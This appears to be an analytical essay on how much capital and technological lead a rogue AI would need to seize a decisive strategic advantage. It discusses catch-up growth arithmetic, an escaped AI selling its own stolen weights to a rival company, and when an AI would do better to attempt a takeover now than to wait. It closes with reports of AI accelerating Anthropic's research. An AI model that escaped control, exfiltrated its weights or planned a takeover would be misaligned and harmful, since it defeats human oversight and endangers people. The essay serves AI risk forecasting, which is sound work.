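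### Catching up with a richer rival

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider how long a poor agent needs to catch up with a rich one. (Mark Xu wrote the essay from interviews with Carl Shulman.) An employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund leaves with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. If R is the ratio of the fund's wealth to the employee's, and the employee's wealth multiplies g times as fast as the fund's each year, then

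years to catch up = ln R ÷ ln g

With R at 10,000 and g at 2, this gives the essay's answer of about 13 years. The essay describes a g of 2 as a "2x higher yearly growth rate", which could also mean that the employee earns 10 per cent a year and the fund 5. A reader who took it that way calculated that catching up would take almost two centuries. The table shows that case as a g of about 1.05, because 1.10 ÷ 1.05 = 1.048.

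| How many times as fast the poorer side's wealth multiplies | Years to catch up from $100 million | Years to catch up from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.048 | 198 | 148.5 |
| 1.1 | 96.6 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

Starting capital matters most when the AI's technological lead is small. Beginning with $1 billion instead of $100 million saves the AI about 24 years if the ratio of its wealth to its rival's grows by a factor of 1.1 each year, but only one year if the ratio grows by a factor of 10.

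The bottom row is also the hardest to believe. If the rival grew by 5 per cent a year, the AI would have to multiply its wealth by 10.5 every year. It would have about $116 billion after three years and would need to gain more than $1 trillion in the fourth. The AI would struggle to do this without tax officials, suppliers and the rival noticing.

Several readers objected to measuring power by wealth at all. One argued that a company can own resources on paper while somebody else uses them for something else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared a rogue AI to Cortés and Pizarro, whose small forces defeated far larger empires. Readers of Grace's post had already argued about these conquests. A few hundred Spaniards won without reinforcements from Europe, but they also took leaders hostage, carried diseases that local people had no immunity to, and gained many local allies, which is partly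 why they didn't have to pay for an army as large as their opponents'. An AI with a lead might also recruit one side in an existing conflict, in which case trust would help it more than money.

### What the AI knows is worth money

The employee who leaves the hedge fund also takes the fund's trading strategies. Xu and Shulman argue that this knowledge might be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than 0.01 per cent, because the employee could sell it to a competitor. A rogue AI is in a similar position because it has a copy of its own weights, which are the main product of the company that trained it.

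Their example is a company called Alpha that spends $1 trillion on training an AI called Alice. Alice escapes and offers its weights to a rival, Beta. They assume that a monopoly on models like Alice is worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition between two sellers halves the total profits, and that Beta gets 10 to 50 per cent of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from the assumptions:

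$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

Multiplying the high ends gives $3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion. Getting $1.5 trillion requires leaving out the loss from competition. That loss may also be larger than half, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. Xu acknowledged that he was unsure about this and had found no data on it.

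Even the lowest figure, $50 billion, would leave Alice 20 times poorer than a trillion-dollar rival instead of 10,000 times poorer. If Alice's wealth doubled relative to the rival's each year, it would catch up in a little over four years instead of 13.

Alice would have to complete the sale first. Beta might hesitate to pay $50 billion to a system that had just escaped from its last owner, and Xu and Shulman list distrust of rogue AI and the legal protection of stolen property among Beta's problems. Once Beta had the weights, Alice couldn't easily make it pay. The weights are also worth most to a company that is well behind, since a company with an equally good model has little reason to buy them.

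The essay's estimate assumes that investors see advanced AI coming and spend accordingly. The essay quotes Christiano's argument that if one company could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, another would probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that merely transformed the world. Knowledge would then be very valuable property, but the same investment would make it harder for any single AI to get far ahead.

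### Causing a catastrophe without ruling afterwards

An AI could do enormous damage without being able to rule the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala introduces a lower threshold than a decisive strategic advantage. He calls it a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI might reach it with a few "crucial capabilities" while remaining worse than people at other things. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

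Money probably matters less for destruction than for lasting control. Sotala observes that a person authorised to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, and governments don't sell that access. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, defines a decisive advantage as the ability and political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. To do that, an AI would have to keep paying indefinitely to monitor laboratories worldwide, maintain its own equipment and discourage rebellion, whereas destruction can be over quickly.

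Once an AI controlled the world, however, it might not need money to get electricity and labour. In Thompson's game of trade and theft, buying is better than stealing only if somebody can punish the thief. An AI that nobody could punish could take what it needed. Lasting control would require many more resources than a single act of destruction, but the AI would therefore need most of its money before it gained control.

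An AI might also run out of time before it ran out of money. Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success today and would have a 40 per cent chance after two years of preparation, but its rival has a 90 per cent chance of acting within those two years. Waiting gives it a 4 per cent chance overall, so it does better to act now, and income that would arrive next year doesn't help it.

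Money would help this AI if it shortened the preparation. If a larger budget cut the two years to six months, and the chance of the rival acting first fell to 50 per cent, waiting would give a 20 per cent chance of success. The AI would then have good reason to raise the money and delay its attempt.

### Designs still have to be built and tested

How much money an AI needs to start depends partly on how it gets ahead. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes three sudden routes to a decisive advantage and a gradual one in which people hand over more and more work to AIs.

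In a hardware overhang, powerful computers are already cheap and plentiful when somebody discovers how to run a general AI on them, so a small budget could pay for thousands of AIs. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, run on it and use their greater speed to design the next generation. Sotala notes that the need for human workers in manufacturing would limit the pace, so the AI would need largely automated factories. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a more intelligent successor, which takes computing power but perhaps no new factory. A million dollars might therefore be plenty for an AI in a hardware overhang but almost nothing for one attempting a speed explosion.

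Critics of the idea of a decisive advantage doubt that intelligence turns into power so easily. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, asks whether a supercomputer might be smarter than a person but have little power over them, as an elephant has little power over a mouse. Pimpale summarises more practical objections. A new weapon may require a lot of electricity and many physical experiments. It may fail when soldiers use it outside a test site, or the victim may still retaliate. Secrets may leak before the weapon is ready.

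An AI with a technological lead can still be short of money for testing. Suppose it has a better design than anyone else, but needs five prototypes at $40 million each to get it working. With $1 million a month, the AI would need nearly 17 years to pay for them. Even if it understands the design well enough to need only one prototype, it still has to save for 40 months. An investor could end the wait, so money is the binding constraint despite the AI's lead.

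A sensible AI would probably start with a cheaper product, such as software, which needs no factory. The profits from a very good program could pay for the first prototype. An AI whose lead covers many fields can therefore start with little money, but one that is ahead only in rocket design needs a great deal before it earns anything. Construction and laboratory delays would slow down both.

### How near is such a lead?

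AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that the pace of progress in capabilities in general had roughly doubled, with a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3.

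METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this estimate from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

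Figures from Anthropic's staff are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Staff who used its best internal model later told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though this estimate came from interviews and informal polls.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains why such large gains at work might only double overall progress. AI speeds up research but doesn't directly provide more chips or data, and good ideas get harder to find. Linch adds that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb wouldn't have finished in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. The same limit applies to any AI that can design things faster than it can build them.

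Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is AI making its models improve at twice the earlier pace. In August 2026, Anthropic said it hadn't reached this threshold, but in a later filing for investors, it said it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

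These disagreements are about whether the pace of progress has doubled, and even a doubling would be far from a decisive lead. Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

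METR also compared Anthropic with its own past, but a lead depends on what rivals are doing. In a year, Anthropic would gain about 11 months on a rival that still improved at the old pace, but about two and a half months on one that had sped up to 1.7 times that pace. Neither gain would be unusual, because leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead in the historical examples Grace summarises. Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely when AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, because several projects can advance together.

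A small lead could grow quickly if each improvement made the next one faster. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over that period. Bostrom argues that when progress accelerates like this, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. This is a serious reason to doubt any estimate based on today's modest gaps, though Mowshowitz allows that the figures could be wrong or that progress could run into bottlenecks.

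Even then, the company that built the AI would have the lead before any escaped copy did. The copy would lose access to the company's chips and data, while the company kept improving its models. At the current pace, a copy that spent a year in hiding would fall behind by as much progress as used to take nearly two years. If it planned to raise money by selling what it knew, it would have to find a buyer soon, because its knowledge would lose value with each new model.
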